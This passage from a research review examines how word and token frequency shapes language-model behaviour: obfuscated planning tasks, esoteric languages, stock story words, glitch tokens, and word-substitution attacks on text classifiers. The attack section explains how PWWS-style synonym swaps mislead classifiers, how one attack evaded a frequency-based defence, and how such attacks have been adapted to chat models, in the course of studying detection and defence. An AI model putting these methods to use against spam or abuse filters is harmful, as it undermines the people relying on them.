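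The closest matched test uses planning tasks, which require finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal, such as delivering packages by truck. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new tasks of eight types. They made a second version of each, replacing the name of every action, object and relation with a random string. The logical structure stayed the same, and conventional planning programs solve exactly as many tasks either way. The models had no tools.

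| Model | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |

All five models did worse with random names, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks. Some of this small drop may be chance, since it solved four more truck-delivery tasks with random names than with ordinary ones. It also reasoned for much longer with random names, sometimes reaching its 65,536-token limit, so, as with o1, the accuracy scores alone understate the effect.

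Gemini's success isn't explained by its recognising familiar puzzles under the new names. Corrêa and colleagues read its reasoning and found that it regularly identified four of the eight types, including the box-pushing game Sokoban, but never identified the other four. With the new names, it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, a drop of 7% for the recognised types and 5% for the others.

This is still not a clean test of frequency, because a random string removes a word's meaning as well as its familiarity. A model can infer from the name "drive" what the action is for, which helps it choose a sensible plan. Researchers could separate the effects of meaning and familiarity by using common but irrelevant words, such as calling the action "banana" instead of "drive". If unfamiliar names are the problem, models should do much better with "banana" than with a random string, but if the loss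 of meaning is the problem, "banana" should not help and could even mislead them.

The gap is far larger in programming. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave five models 80 problems to solve in Python and in five obscure languages. The best models solved every problem in Python, but no model solved more than 11.2% in any of the obscure languages. Showing the models three worked examples first barely helped. The software site GitHub lists 684,596 projects under Python, but only 2,028 under Brainfuck and 11 under Shakespeare, two of the obscure languages.

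Rarity only partly explains the scores, since the designers made these languages difficult on purpose. Brainfuck has eight commands, and even simple arithmetic takes a long and fragile program. The scores also don't follow the project counts. The best result was in Befunge-98, which has 86 projects, while no model solved anything in Whitespace, which has 125. Sharma and Chopra class Befunge-98 with the better-represented languages and Whitespace with the scarcer ones, but their own counts don't support this.

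These scores also don't describe what newer systems can do with tools. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, a follow-up from June 2026, let models edit files and run code. According to *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (2026), GPT-5.4 then solved 99.7% of the problems across four of the languages, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%, and Kimi K2.5 solved 11.3%. The two strongest models often wrote a Python program that generated the Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code. When the researchers forbade this, performance fell sharply.

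These models had turned a rare task into a common one, as a model does when it runs a program to decode a cipher. This can prevent the errors without changing the model's preferences, so the bias could reappear on tasks that no program can do.

### The lighthouse keeper

Post-training on people's preferences between answers may also give a model habits that pretraining did not. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, looked for such habits in fiction. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small OLMo reasoning model to write a story, using five wordings of the request 1,000 times each.

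At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the 20,000 stories. "Lighthouse" was in 51.2% of them and the name "Elias" in 26.5%. The other words included the names Mara and Elara and occupations such as clockmaker and librarian. "Elias" occurred 2,428 times per million words in the stories, compared with 2.7 in contemporary novels and 4.0 in the fiction in OLMo's pretraining text, so pretraining frequency can't explain how often the name appeared.

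OLMo's post-training data are also public, so Hamilton and Mimno could trace the words through its stages. The words appeared in 3.0% of the stories that the model learned to imitate, 8.0% of the preferred stories in the preference data, and 10.9% of the stories used for reinforcement learning. These rates suggest that the later stages are the source, but the models didn't simply copy the word frequencies in the post-training data. The words appeared in only 3.8% of all the post-training stories, and "Elias" occurred 52.7 times per million words in those stories, about 1/46 of its rate in the models' output.

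A formula for this kind of training shows how a small share of the data could have a large effect. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, give it for reinforcement learning with a penalty on drifting from the original model:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\times e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the original model assigns to answer *y* given prompt *x*, $R$ is the reward, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior. Suppose 2% of a model's stories include a lighthouse, and those stories earn a slightly higher reward than the rest, with a difference of $4\beta$. Training then multiplies their odds by $e^4$, or about 55, which raises their share of the output to 53%. The model's final preferences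 depend on its original probabilities and the reward, neither of which measures how often lighthouses appear in the post-training data.

It is unclear why lighthouse stories would earn a higher reward. Many of the post-training stories contained copyrighted characters or adult content, and Hamilton and Mimno speculate, without testing this, that training steers models away from these and towards bland, safe stories. The data for the three commercial models are secret, so even the role of preference data in those models can only be inferred from OLMo.

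A request for a story has no wrong answer, so this isn't the kind of error that GPT-4 made with "owl". But it makes general word counts a poor guide to the probabilities a post-trained model assigns to words. *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much preference training contributes to a model's overuse of a word, which could help researchers correct those counts.

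### Frontier models and rare word sequences

Clark and colleagues found that nine models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.5, all used rare word sequences more often than good student essays on the same assignments did. If models simply preferred common text, their writing should consist of common phrases. The researchers counted pairs of adjacent words that never occur in a reference collection, and measured how predictable each text was to a simple model based on runs of three words. The words in a rare sequence can be ordinary, as in the researchers' example, "reader-patience budget".

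They also translated the models' conversations, coding replies and essays into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but changes the wording. The rare sequences became less frequent for almost all the frontier models. Translation tends to produce common phrasing, so some of this drop might happen with any text. But the drop was small or absent for the Llama models and for the version of OLMo without post-training. It was larger for the OLMo version trained on instructions and larger still for the one trained to reason, which is good evidence that post-training causes the habit.

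Clark and colleagues suspect a pressure to be brief. Long answers take more compute, and a reward for correct solutions doesn't depend on how easily a person can read them. To test this, they trained a small Qwen model to turn descriptions of events into sentences, with a penalty for each token. The formula above implies that the shorter of two equally correct sentences gains $\lambda\Delta/\beta$ in log odds, where $\lambda$ is the penalty per token and $\Delta$ is the number of tokens saved. With their highest penalty of 0.1 and a $\beta$ of 0.04, saving one token adds 2.5, which multiplies the odds by about 12.

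The model learned to prefer shorter wording. When the researchers removed the penalty on drifting, the model left out the optional "that" in sentences such as "knew that the answer was wrong" more than 98% of the time. It also left out "that" in constructions it hadn't practised. It preferred the shorter form in only one of four unrelated constructions, writing "the old house's roof" instead of "the roof of the old house". So a length penalty can change a model's grammar, but the experiment doesn't establish that such a penalty produces rare word sequences or that frontier developers apply a similar pressure.

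The claim that models simply prefer text that is common in human writing is therefore wrong for current models. McCoy and colleagues' account can still hold, because its prior is the probability the model itself assigns to text, and post-training can make a phrase probable for the model even if people hardly ever use it. But their tests relied on outside measures of probability, such as GPT-2's. If a newer model assigns different probabilities, some sentences in the "improbable" group may no longer be improbable for it, and a smaller gap in accuracy between the groups might mean only that the groups are out of date.

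Newer models can also have a narrower vocabulary while combining words in stranger ways. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compared models' news writing with *New York Times* articles and found that newer, instruction-tuned models varied their words and grammar less than older models without such tuning. The overuse of rare sequences also does not necessarily grow with each release. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of Clark and colleagues' 21 comparisons of features that make text hard to read.

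### A test for current models

Repeating the o1 tests unchanged would probably reveal little, because current models may score close to 100% on all of them. Researchers need harder tasks that current models get right perhaps 60 to 80% of the time. They could use longer messages or encode each message twice with different ciphers. They could also turn off tools so that the model can't write a program to decode the message. Freshly generated messages would rule out memorised answers.

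The probable and improbable answers should contain the same words in different orders, as in the original experiments, and the same number of tokens. Common and rare tasks should need the same number of steps. Counting reasoning tokens would show whether a model was reasoning longer to reach the same accuracy. If accuracy and reasoning length were the same for probable and improbable answers on tasks this hard, reasoning training would have removed the bias there. If only reasoning length differed, the model would be compensating for the bias, and a strict limit on reasoning should make the errors return.

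A separate measure of the model's expectations would make the result easier to interpret. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) gives a model a random string of letters and asks which of the 26 possible shifts produced it. A random string gives no evidence for any particular shift, so any consistent preference must come from the model. So far the method has been tried only on small models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families.

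OLMo 3 would be the best model to test first, because versions from before and after each stage of post-training are public. Researchers could give every version the same ciphers and see at which stage the gap narrows. They could also encode names such as "Elian" in otherwise ordinary sentences. If the later versions made fewer mistakes overall than the pretrained one but wrote "Elias" for "Elian" more often, post-training would have weakened the old bias and added a new one.

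## Does rare wording explain why word-substitution attacks work?

A text classifier assigns each text one of a few labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Spam filters and abusive-comment detectors are also classifiers. A word-substitution attack replaces some words with near-synonyms until the classifier changes its label, although a person would still give the text the original label.

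The attacking program typically deletes each word in turn to find the ones that most affect the classifier's confidence in the right label. It then tries synonyms for the most important word, keeps the one that lowers that confidence most, and repeats this with the next most important word until the label changes. *Less is More* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a film review that finds it "hard to imagine that even very small children will be impressed". Replacing "hard" with "challenging" misled the classifier.

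"Challenging" is the rarer word, so perhaps classifiers have learned too little about rare words to correctly label texts that contain them. In grammar tests, rare words did little harm on average, but more when the answer depended on knowing a particular word. Judging whether a review is favourable often depends on knowing a particular word too.

### Detecting an attack by its rare words

Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) introduced the frequency explanation in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*. They trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, further to label film reviews and then attacked it. With a strong attack called PWWS, the original words were typically about 12 times as common in the training reviews as their replacements. The ratio was still about 7 after excluding replacements that never occurred in those reviews. The counts don't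 cover RoBERTa's pretraining text, where many of the replacements may be common.

Their detection method tries to undo the attack:

1. Find every word whose count in the training reviews is below a threshold.
2. List its synonyms from WordNet, along with words that occur in similar contexts.
3. Replace the rare word with the most common word on the list, if that is more common than the original.
4. Run the classifier on both versions. If its confidence in the first label drops by more than a set amount, treat the text as an attack.

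In one example, PWWS turned a "smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" into an "impertinent odoriferous" one, and RoBERTa changed its label from positive to negative. The method restored "smart" and "sweet", and RoBERTa labeled the text positive again with 99.9% confidence.

The table shows results for RoBERTa on IMDb film reviews. The random attack swaps randomly chosen words for random synonyms. The prioritized attack also picks words at random, but uses the synonym that most lowers the classifier's confidence. The genetic attack makes many altered versions of a review and repeatedly builds on the most successful ones.

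| Attack | Original words more common by a factor of | Accuracy under attack (%) | Accuracy after rewording (%) | Attacks detected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67 | 87.3 | 91.0 | 83.5 |
| Prioritized | 55 | 41.5 | 85.9 | 92.0 |
| Genetic | 16 | 47.7 | 80.6 | 81.5 |
| PWWS | 12 | 41.0 | 75.4 | 76.4 |

The method also flagged 9.3% of unaltered reviews, which would be a serious problem where attacks are rare. If one review in 100 were a PWWS attack, only about one in 13 flagged reviews would be an attack. On SST-2, which contains much shorter review texts, the method detected 57% to 75% of attacks and wrongly flagged 11.4% of unaltered texts.

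### N-gram frequency descent

Lu, Liu and colleagues extended the idea from single words to sequences. They define the n-gram frequency of a text *x* with *L* words as the average count of its n-grams in the classifier's training text:

$$F_n(x)=\frac{c_1+c_2+\cdots+c_m}{m}$$

Here *m* = *L* − *n* + 1 is the number of n-grams in the text, and $c_i$ is the count of the *i*-th n-gram. An altered text $x'$ shows n-gram frequency descent if $F_n(x')<F_n(x)$.

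A swap can lower the frequency of word pairs even when it introduces a more common word. In another version of the review about small children, the attack replaced "impressed" with "stunning", which occurs 22 times in the training text instead of 6. The two word pairs containing "impressed" occur once and four times, but the pairs containing "stunning" never occur. "Will be stunning by" is ungrammatical, so an unseen pair may just indicate a bad substitution.

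They ran six attacks on three classifiers, using 1,000 test examples from IMDb and AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic. The table shows the percentage of successful attacks that lowered, left unchanged or raised the n-gram frequency.

| *n* | Lower | Unchanged | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.3 | 0.8 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 93.5 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 87.3 | 10.6 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 72.6 | 26.2 | 1.2 |

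The share falls for longer sequences because many of them never occurred in the training text, either before or after the swap.

One very common word can determine the result, because the measure averages raw counts. Suppose an attack replaces a word that occurs 10,000 times with one that occurs 5,000 times, and four words that occur 100 times each with words that occur 1,000 times each. Four of the five swaps introduce a more common word, but the total count falls by 1,400, so the text still shows a descent.

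### Random swaps lower frequency too

These percentages are weak evidence unless random swaps lower frequency less often than attacks do. Suppose four synonyms account for 90, 6, 3 and 1 of every 100 uses. A word picked from running text will be the most common of the four 90% of the time, and then any swap introduces a rarer word. Counting swaps from the other three words as well, 95% of random swaps would lower the frequency. The 91% for real attacks could therefore simply reflect how unevenly synonyms are used. *Less is More* gives no matching percentage for random swaps, though it notes that most swaps lower the frequency when *n* is large.

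In a more direct test, the researchers made two versions of each IMDb test review, one with random word swaps that lowered n-gram frequency and one with random swaps that raised it. Compared with the originals, a classifier was less confident of the right label on the rarer versions and about equally confident on the more common ones. The researchers did not choose the swaps to mislead the classifier, so this is evidence that rare wording does some harm by itself.

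But the comparison doesn't show that rarity explains successful attacks. It covered only one classifier, a small neural network of an older type. Rare synonyms may also be worse synonyms. In one IMDb review, PWWS changed "good fun" to "undecomposed fun", but "undecomposed" can mean "good" only when describing something that hasn't rotted. Replacing an unusual word of praise with "good" would keep the meaning much better.

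The results from Mozes and colleagues are more informative. The random and prioritized attacks lowered word frequency by similar amounts, but RoBERTa's accuracy fell from about 93% to 87.3% under the random attack and to 41.5% under the prioritized one. Random rare synonyms therefore lowered accuracy by about 6 points, and choosing the most harmful synonyms lowered it by another 46. PWWS reduced accuracy as much as the prioritized attack did, with a much smaller drop in word frequency.

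*Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022) found no meaningful difference between successful and failed attacks in how much rarer the replacements were than the original words. With an attack called TextFooler, for example, the original words were about 12 times as common as the replacements in both cases. If rarity made attacks work, successful attacks should have used rarer replacements. Some reviews may be harder to attack than others, which could hide a small effect. But among attacks written by people, success had a correlation of 0.26 with how much the classifier relied on the replaced words.

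Rare words may matter because they give an attacker more options. When Mozes and colleagues allowed only replacements as common as the originals, the attacks became much weaker. But this restriction also left fewer synonyms to try, so either the lack of rare words or the smaller choice of synonyms could explain the result. A better test would give the attacking program equally long lists of common and rare synonyms and have people check that every replacement kept the meaning.

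### Attacks that rely less on rare words

People can mislead classifiers without using especially rare words. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), 43 people altered IMDb reviews to mislead RoBERTa. The words they replaced were typically less than twice as common as the replacements. The participants needed about 11 queries to the classifier per successful example, while one automated attack needed about 140,000. *Identifying Adversarial Sentences by Analyzing Text Complexity* (2019) found adversarial text whose words were slightly more common than those in human text, such as "responses" instead of "reactions".

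Frequency-guided detection also works less well on attacks that choose words to fit the context. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) tested it on BAE, which uses a language model to suggest replacements. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the method caught 88% of PWWS attacks on IMDb reviews but 62% of BAE attacks. On SST-2, it caught 80% of PWWS attacks and 35% of BAE attacks. The paper's own detector, which looks for unusual patterns in the classifier's internal representation of a text rather than for rare words, caught 94% of the BAE attacks on IMDb reviews.

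An attacker who knows about the frequency-based defence can largely avoid it. Wang, Xiong and He (2021), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, tested this on AG News with a small neural network. The defence kept accuracy at 75.8% under an ordinary PWWS attack. When the attacking program could also test its changes against the defence, accuracy fell to 45.4%, not much better than the 37.1% without a defence. They suggest that the program may have switched to common words.

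Their alternative replaces most of a text's words with random synonyms, repeats this 25 times, and adds up the classifier's scores for the versions. If the combined result differs from the original label, it treats the text as an attack. Five attacks on BERT had reduced its accuracy on IMDb reviews to an average of 14.6%. Frequency-guided rewording raised this to 82.0%, and the random method to 88.7%.

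Random synonyms tend to be rarer than the words they replace, so the random method probably corrects many labels without making the wording more common overall. If rare wording were the main problem, the method should not have worked so well. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attack depends on a particular combination of words, so changing enough of them makes the attack fail.

### Training on rarer wording

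Lu, Liu and colleagues also used frequency to make classifiers more robust. In adversarial training, a classifier practises on altered examples that keep their correct labels. In the version they adapted, each word becomes a blend of its synonyms:

$$\tilde{x}_i=\sum_j w_j^{(i)} s_j^{(i)}$$

Here $s_j^{(i)}$ is the internal representation of the *j*-th synonym of word *i*, and the weights $w_j^{(i)}$ add up to 1. The usual method uses gradients to find which synonyms increase the classifier's error, then gives them more weight. The new method instead gives more weight to synonyms that lower the n-gram frequency, using counts of single words or word pairs.

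The table gives percentages averaged over three classifiers. Accuracy under attack is also averaged over three attacks.

| Training method | IMDb, under attack | AG News, under attack | IMDb, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.7 | 59.1 | 90.1 |
| Guided by gradients | 68.2 | 86.1 | 86.7 |
| Guided by word frequency | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.2 |
| Guided by pair frequency | 69.3 | 85.5 | 89.1 |

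Training guided by pair frequency did slightly better than training guided by gradients on IMDb and slightly worse on AG News. It also kept more of the classifiers' accuracy on unaltered IMDb reviews. This result is useful to developers regardless of why the attacks work.

The result fits the learning account, under which more practice with rare words should help. But training with synonyms also teaches a classifier to treat them alike, however common they are. A simpler experiment gives some evidence that frequency itself matters. The researchers added reworded examples to the training data, and robustness was highest when they chose the rewording by the frequency of word pairs. Robustness was lower when they used longer sequences. They say this is because almost any swap makes a longer sequence rarer, so the choice becomes nearly random.

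### Rare and common wording in prompts

The RoBERTa model in these experiments had 125 million parameters, far fewer than current chat models have. Researchers have adapted word-substitution attacks to chat models. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) describes one such method, and *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes attacks that lower a model's stated confidence in its answer. One of those attacks tries five synonyms for a word and keeps the one that lowers this confidence most, so it doesn't choose words for their rarity.

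*Adam's Law*, from April 2026, tests the effect of wording on language models more directly. It proposes that when two prompts mean the same thing, a model will do better with the one that uses more common words. Neither prompt is chosen to mislead the model, so an attacker's selection can't explain any difference in performance.

The researchers had GPT-4o-mini write 20 versions of each question or sentence, ten in more common words and ten in rarer ones. They measured the frequency of a version with *K* words as the geometric mean of its word frequencies:

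$$\text{sfreq}(x)=\left(\prod_{k=1}^{K}\text{wfreq}(x_k)\right)^{1/K}$$

This is equivalent to averaging the words' Zipf frequencies, so two words at 6 and 4 average 5. They kept the most common and the rarest version, but only if all three annotators agreed that both meant the same as the original. For example, this left 738 of 1,319 school maths problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

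| Model | Maths, rare | Maths, common | Common sense, rare | Common sense, common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.7 | 68.7 | 67.5 | 69.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.6 | 71.5 | 70.4 | 72.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5 | 88.8 | 75.3 | 77.0 |

Common wording raised accuracy by about 8 points in maths and 2 points on common-sense questions. It also helped three models choose the right software tool for a request, by 2.6 to 6.1 points, but the test had only about 114 requests, so this amounts to three to seven more correct answers. In translation from English into 100 languages, common wording raised DeepSeek-V3's BLEU score in 99 languages and GPT-4o-mini's in 95. BLEU measures how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation.

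The main comparisons leave out the original wording, so they don't show whether common words help or rare words hurt. Someone who already writes in ordinary language might gain nothing by rewording a prompt.

Some of the rare versions also changed the meaning, even though annotators had checked them. A sentence about feral children who may have experienced "severe child abuse or trauma" became one about "intense child exploitation or mental harm". A model that translated the new sentence faithfully would still lose points, because the reference translation matches the original sentence.

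Complexity could also explain part of the difference, since the instructions asked for "more complex" words in the rare versions and "simpler" words in the common ones. The researchers checked this for translation by comparing 144 pairs with equally deep grammatical structures. Common wording still scored 4.8 BLEU points higher, so sentence structure doesn't explain the whole difference. This check doesn't account for changes in meaning.

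Larger models were at least as sensitive to wording as smaller ones. In Qwen2.5, the difference in maths was 5.2 points for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) and 7.6 points for the largest (72 billion). This fits poorly with the idea that rare wording causes trouble mainly because small models lack the capacity to learn it.

*Adam's Law* also offers a proof, but of a narrower claim. It writes a model's average loss per word (the negative log probability) as

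$$\ell(x)=-\ln \text{sfreq}(x)+\bar{\delta}+\bar{\eta}$$

where $\bar{\delta}$ is the error in the model's estimates of word frequency and $\bar{\eta}$ is the effect of context. If two versions differ enough in frequency to outweigh these terms, the more common one must be more probable text. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't prove the model will perform better on it, and probability and accuracy did come apart in the grammar tests by White and Arase.

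### Rewording the training data

The researchers also tested whether common wording makes better training data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B to translate from English into four languages, changing only how the English sentences were worded. These are BLEU scores on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Wording of training sentences | Kabuverdianu | Kikuyu | Pangasinan | Latvian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.68 | 1.28 | 4.51 | 4.20 |
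| Rare | 4.39 | 1.42 | 3.91 | 3.22 |
| Common | 5.25 | 1.24 | 3.78 | 3.92 |
| Common, in order from rarest to most common | 5.40 | 1.66 | 4.91 | 4.60 |

These scores don't support the claim in *Adam's Law* that common wording is better across the languages. Without the special ordering, common wording beat rare wording in only two of the four languages and beat the original wording in only one. On a second measure, which compares short strings of letters, common wording came out ahead in three of the four languages in each comparison. Ordering the sentences from rarest to most common gave the best result in every language on both measures, so the order may matter more than the wording. All the BLEU scores are very low, so even the best of these models translated poorly.

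Most of the models in these experiments are from 2024, and nobody appears to have run the same comparison on the frontier models of late 2026. Rewording the input partly protected RoBERTa from word-substitution attacks, but nobody has tested whether rewording prompts would protect a chat model.

Rewording a prompt with more common words can also change its meaning, because common words are often less precise. *SLAM* (2026), a study of hidden statistical marks in machine-written text, tried to remove the marks by swapping words. BERT's replacements tended to be common and fluent but vaguer than the originals. A reward model scored the resulting text lower than text with awkward, rare synonyms from WordNet, though BERT's method also replaced more of the words. A system that rewords prompts automatically would need to leave drug names and legal terms alone, since a more common word could change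 the question.

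## Why do some vocabulary entries make models fail?

A rare synonym can mislead a classifier, even though the word, or the tokens that make it up, usually appears many times in the model's training text. A few tokens in a model's vocabulary hardly appear there. Early in 2023, ChatGPT answered "distribute" when asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", a string with its own vocabulary entry. Researchers call such an entry a glitch token. If models fail on rare cases because they learned too little about them, the failures should be clearest with these entries.

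### How a string earns a vocabulary entry

Most language models divide text into tokens by byte-pair encoding. Developers run this procedure on a sample of text before they train the model. The vocabulary starts with single characters, or with the bytes that computers use to store them. The procedure finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in the sample, merges it into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is large enough.

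Suppose the sample contains "thin" six times, "this" five times and the username "zqx" seven times. If the earlier pair wins a tie, the first four merges are:

1. "t" and "h" become "th" (11 occurrences).
2. "th" and "i" become "thi" (11).
3. "z" and "q" become "zq" (7).
4. "zq" and "x" become "zqx" (7).

If the developers stop there, "zqx" is a single token, while "thin" is still two, "thi" and "n". The procedure counts occurrences regardless of where they come from, so all seven could be on one web page.

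A tokenizer's vocabulary may come from different text than the model is trained on, so a string such as "zqx" can have its own token but never appear in the model's training text. The model represents each token it reads with a list of numbers called an embedding, and training gives the embedding useful values only if the token appears. Otherwise, the embedding for "zqx" stays close to its starting values or shrinks towards zero, but the tokenizer still turns every "zqx" in a prompt into that token.

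Byte-pair encoding protects models from most rare words by building them out of common pieces. If "zqx" had no entry of its own, for example, the tokenizer would split it into three letters that are common in the training text. The protection fails when a string is common enough in the tokenizer's sample to get its own entry but rare in the training text.

In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced some of these strings to their sources in the public tokenizer data of StarCoder2, an open programming model. Several long tokens came from a single document that repeated mock Latin to show how long a Java variable name can be. Others, including "Ostschwizertütsch", came from one file of Wordle solutions sorted by dialect.

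Merging also leaves fragments in the vocabulary. In the example, "zq" keeps its entry although every "zq" in the sample became part of "zqx", so "zq" may never appear as a separate token in the model's training data.

### Strings that ChatGPT could not repeat

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found the first glitch tokens by accident. When they grouped GPT tokens by their embeddings, the same odd strings kept turning up nearest the centres of the groups. They then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, and gave the few thousand suspect tokens to ChatGPT, which narrowed the list to 374.

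Of these, 241 were mostly pieces of familiar words. ChatGPT repeated "ignty" as "sovereignty" and "ysics" as "physics", much as GPT-4 wrote "own" for "owl" in the cipher tests. The other 133 or so produced stranger results, with ChatGPT often stalling and GPT-3 replying with evasions, insults or unrelated words. Too little training can explain why a model fails to recognise " SolidGoldMagikarp", but not why it answered "distribute".

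Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the text used to build the tokenizer included web pages that the more carefully selected training text left out. The strings' origins fit this explanation. SolidGoldMagikarp was a user of a Reddit forum where members count upwards by posting one number after another. The token " davidjl", which GPT-4 repeated as "jndl" or "JDL", probably came from another member, who had posted there 163,477 times according to Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*. *SolidGoldMagikarp III glitch token archaeology* traces other tokens to video game logs and the software behind online shops. Three Japanese tokens apparently come from an ice cream company's promotion inside a mobile game.

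### Finding under-trained tokens in a model's weights

Because strange behaviour doesn't prove that a token was rare in training, Land and Bartolo looked for more direct evidence in the model's parameters (weights). Many models have separate embeddings for input and output tokens. In these models, an unusually small input embedding suggests that the token rarely appeared in training.

Other models use a single set for both. Training only pushes down the scores of entries that never occur, so they all drift in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo averaged the embeddings of some entries they knew were unused, such as placeholders, to get a reference *u*. They then measured how far each token's embedding *e* points away from it:

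$$C(e,u)=1-\frac{e\cdot u}{\lVert e\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert}$$

A value of zero means the same direction, so a low value marks a suspect.

They tested the most suspicious 2% of tokens with prompts that repeat a string until a normal token would be almost certain to come next. They counted a token as confirmed if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more. In most models, between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary met this test. Llama 3 8B had 556 confirmed tokens out of 128,256.

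OLMo's training text is public, so the measures computed from its weights can be checked against how often each token occurred in training. The two were closely related, for common tokens as well as rare ones. Tests of almost the whole vocabulary found 191 tokens that OLMo could not produce, and 175 of them were among the 2% that the measures had ranked as most suspicious.

The best evidence that training text matters comes from models that share a tokenizer.

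| Tokenizer | Model | Confirmed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's | GPT-2 XL | 67 |
| GPT-2's | Phi-2 | 103 |
| GPT-2's | GPT-J 6B | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX's | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 |
| GPT-NeoX's | Pythia 6.7B | 14 |
| GPT-NeoX's | OLMo v1.7 7B | 178 |

GPT-NeoX was trained on the same text that its developers used to build its tokenizer, and it has very few such tokens. OLMo uses the same tokenizer but was trained on different text, and it has many more. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is on the confirmed list for GPT-J and Phi-2, but not for GPT-2. The entry is identical in all three, so the string itself can't explain the difference. These models also differ in size and design, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but the learning account predicts the pattern and the other two give no particular reason to expect it.

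Developers still often reuse tokenizers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* describes an open model whose tokenizer extends GPT-4o's. Land and Bartolo had found under-trained tokens in the GPT-4o tokenizer that apparently came from Chinese advertisements. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) used the open model's weights to infer what OpenAI had trained on. One commenter objected that the size of an embedding depends on many things besides frequency, which is a fair caution for any model without public token counts from its training data to check against.

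*GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) searches for tokens that make a model uncertain, instead of tokens with small or unusual embeddings. It asks the model to repeat a token and measures the entropy of the model's prediction, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible answers. From a starting token, it estimates the entropy of the 32 tokens with the most similar embeddings, tests the eight with the highest estimates, and moves to the one with the highest measured entropy. Among the first 2,000 tokens it tested in each of ten models, it found an average of 980 that the model could not repeat, compared with 886 for Land and Bartolo's method.

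### Much higher counts in 2026

In *GlitchPatch* (October 2026), Tang, Qi and colleagues reported far more failures. They asked ten open models to repeat each vocabulary entry, spell it character by character, and count its characters. They counted an entry as a glitch token if the model failed any of these tasks. By this standard, 17.17% of entries were glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and 11.86% in Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model from Alibaba.

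The table shows how the count depends on the definition.

| Model | Failed repetition | Failed repetition or spelling | Failed any test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11,733 (9.1%) | 16,579 (12.9%) | 22,026 (17.2%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 10,049 (7.8%) | 13,488 (10.5%) | 15,878 (12.4%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16,884 (6.8%) | 23,706 (9.5%) | 29,451 (11.9%) |
| Mistral-7B | 3,058 (9.6%) | 4,400 (13.8%) | 6,240 (19.5%) |

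The total for Llama-3.1-8B is about 40 times what Land and Bartolo found in Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. The count is still 21 times as high if it includes only entries that failed repetition. Land and Bartolo tested only 2% of the vocabulary, but their check on OLMo suggests that this missed few tokens. The main reason for the difference is probably that they used a stricter standard. They counted a token only if the model gave it a probability below 1% under prompts designed to make repetition easy. Tang and colleagues counted an entry if the model failed to reproduce it exactly in a single answer, so a dropped leading space could count as a failure. They also included entries that hold only part of a character's bytes, which Land and Bartolo left out.

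A model's failure to spell a string or count its letters doesn't show that the string was rare in training. Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, asked eight models to count each letter in 10,000 words. The best, GPT-4o, made a mistake on 17% of the words, and most models failed on more than half. Errors had almost no correlation with word frequency (−0.05 to 0.02) and were only slightly more common in words with rarer tokens (−0.08 to −0.15). They correlated much more strongly with the number of repeated letters (0.45 to 0.72). The words came from an existing frequency list, so the study probably provides little evidence about strings that are almost absent from training, but it shows that models often miscount letters in common words.

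Tang and colleagues reply that the models pass the length test on at least 80% of their vocabulary, so the failures depend on the token and can't be due only to a general weakness in counting. That is true, but tokens also differ in their length and repeated letters.

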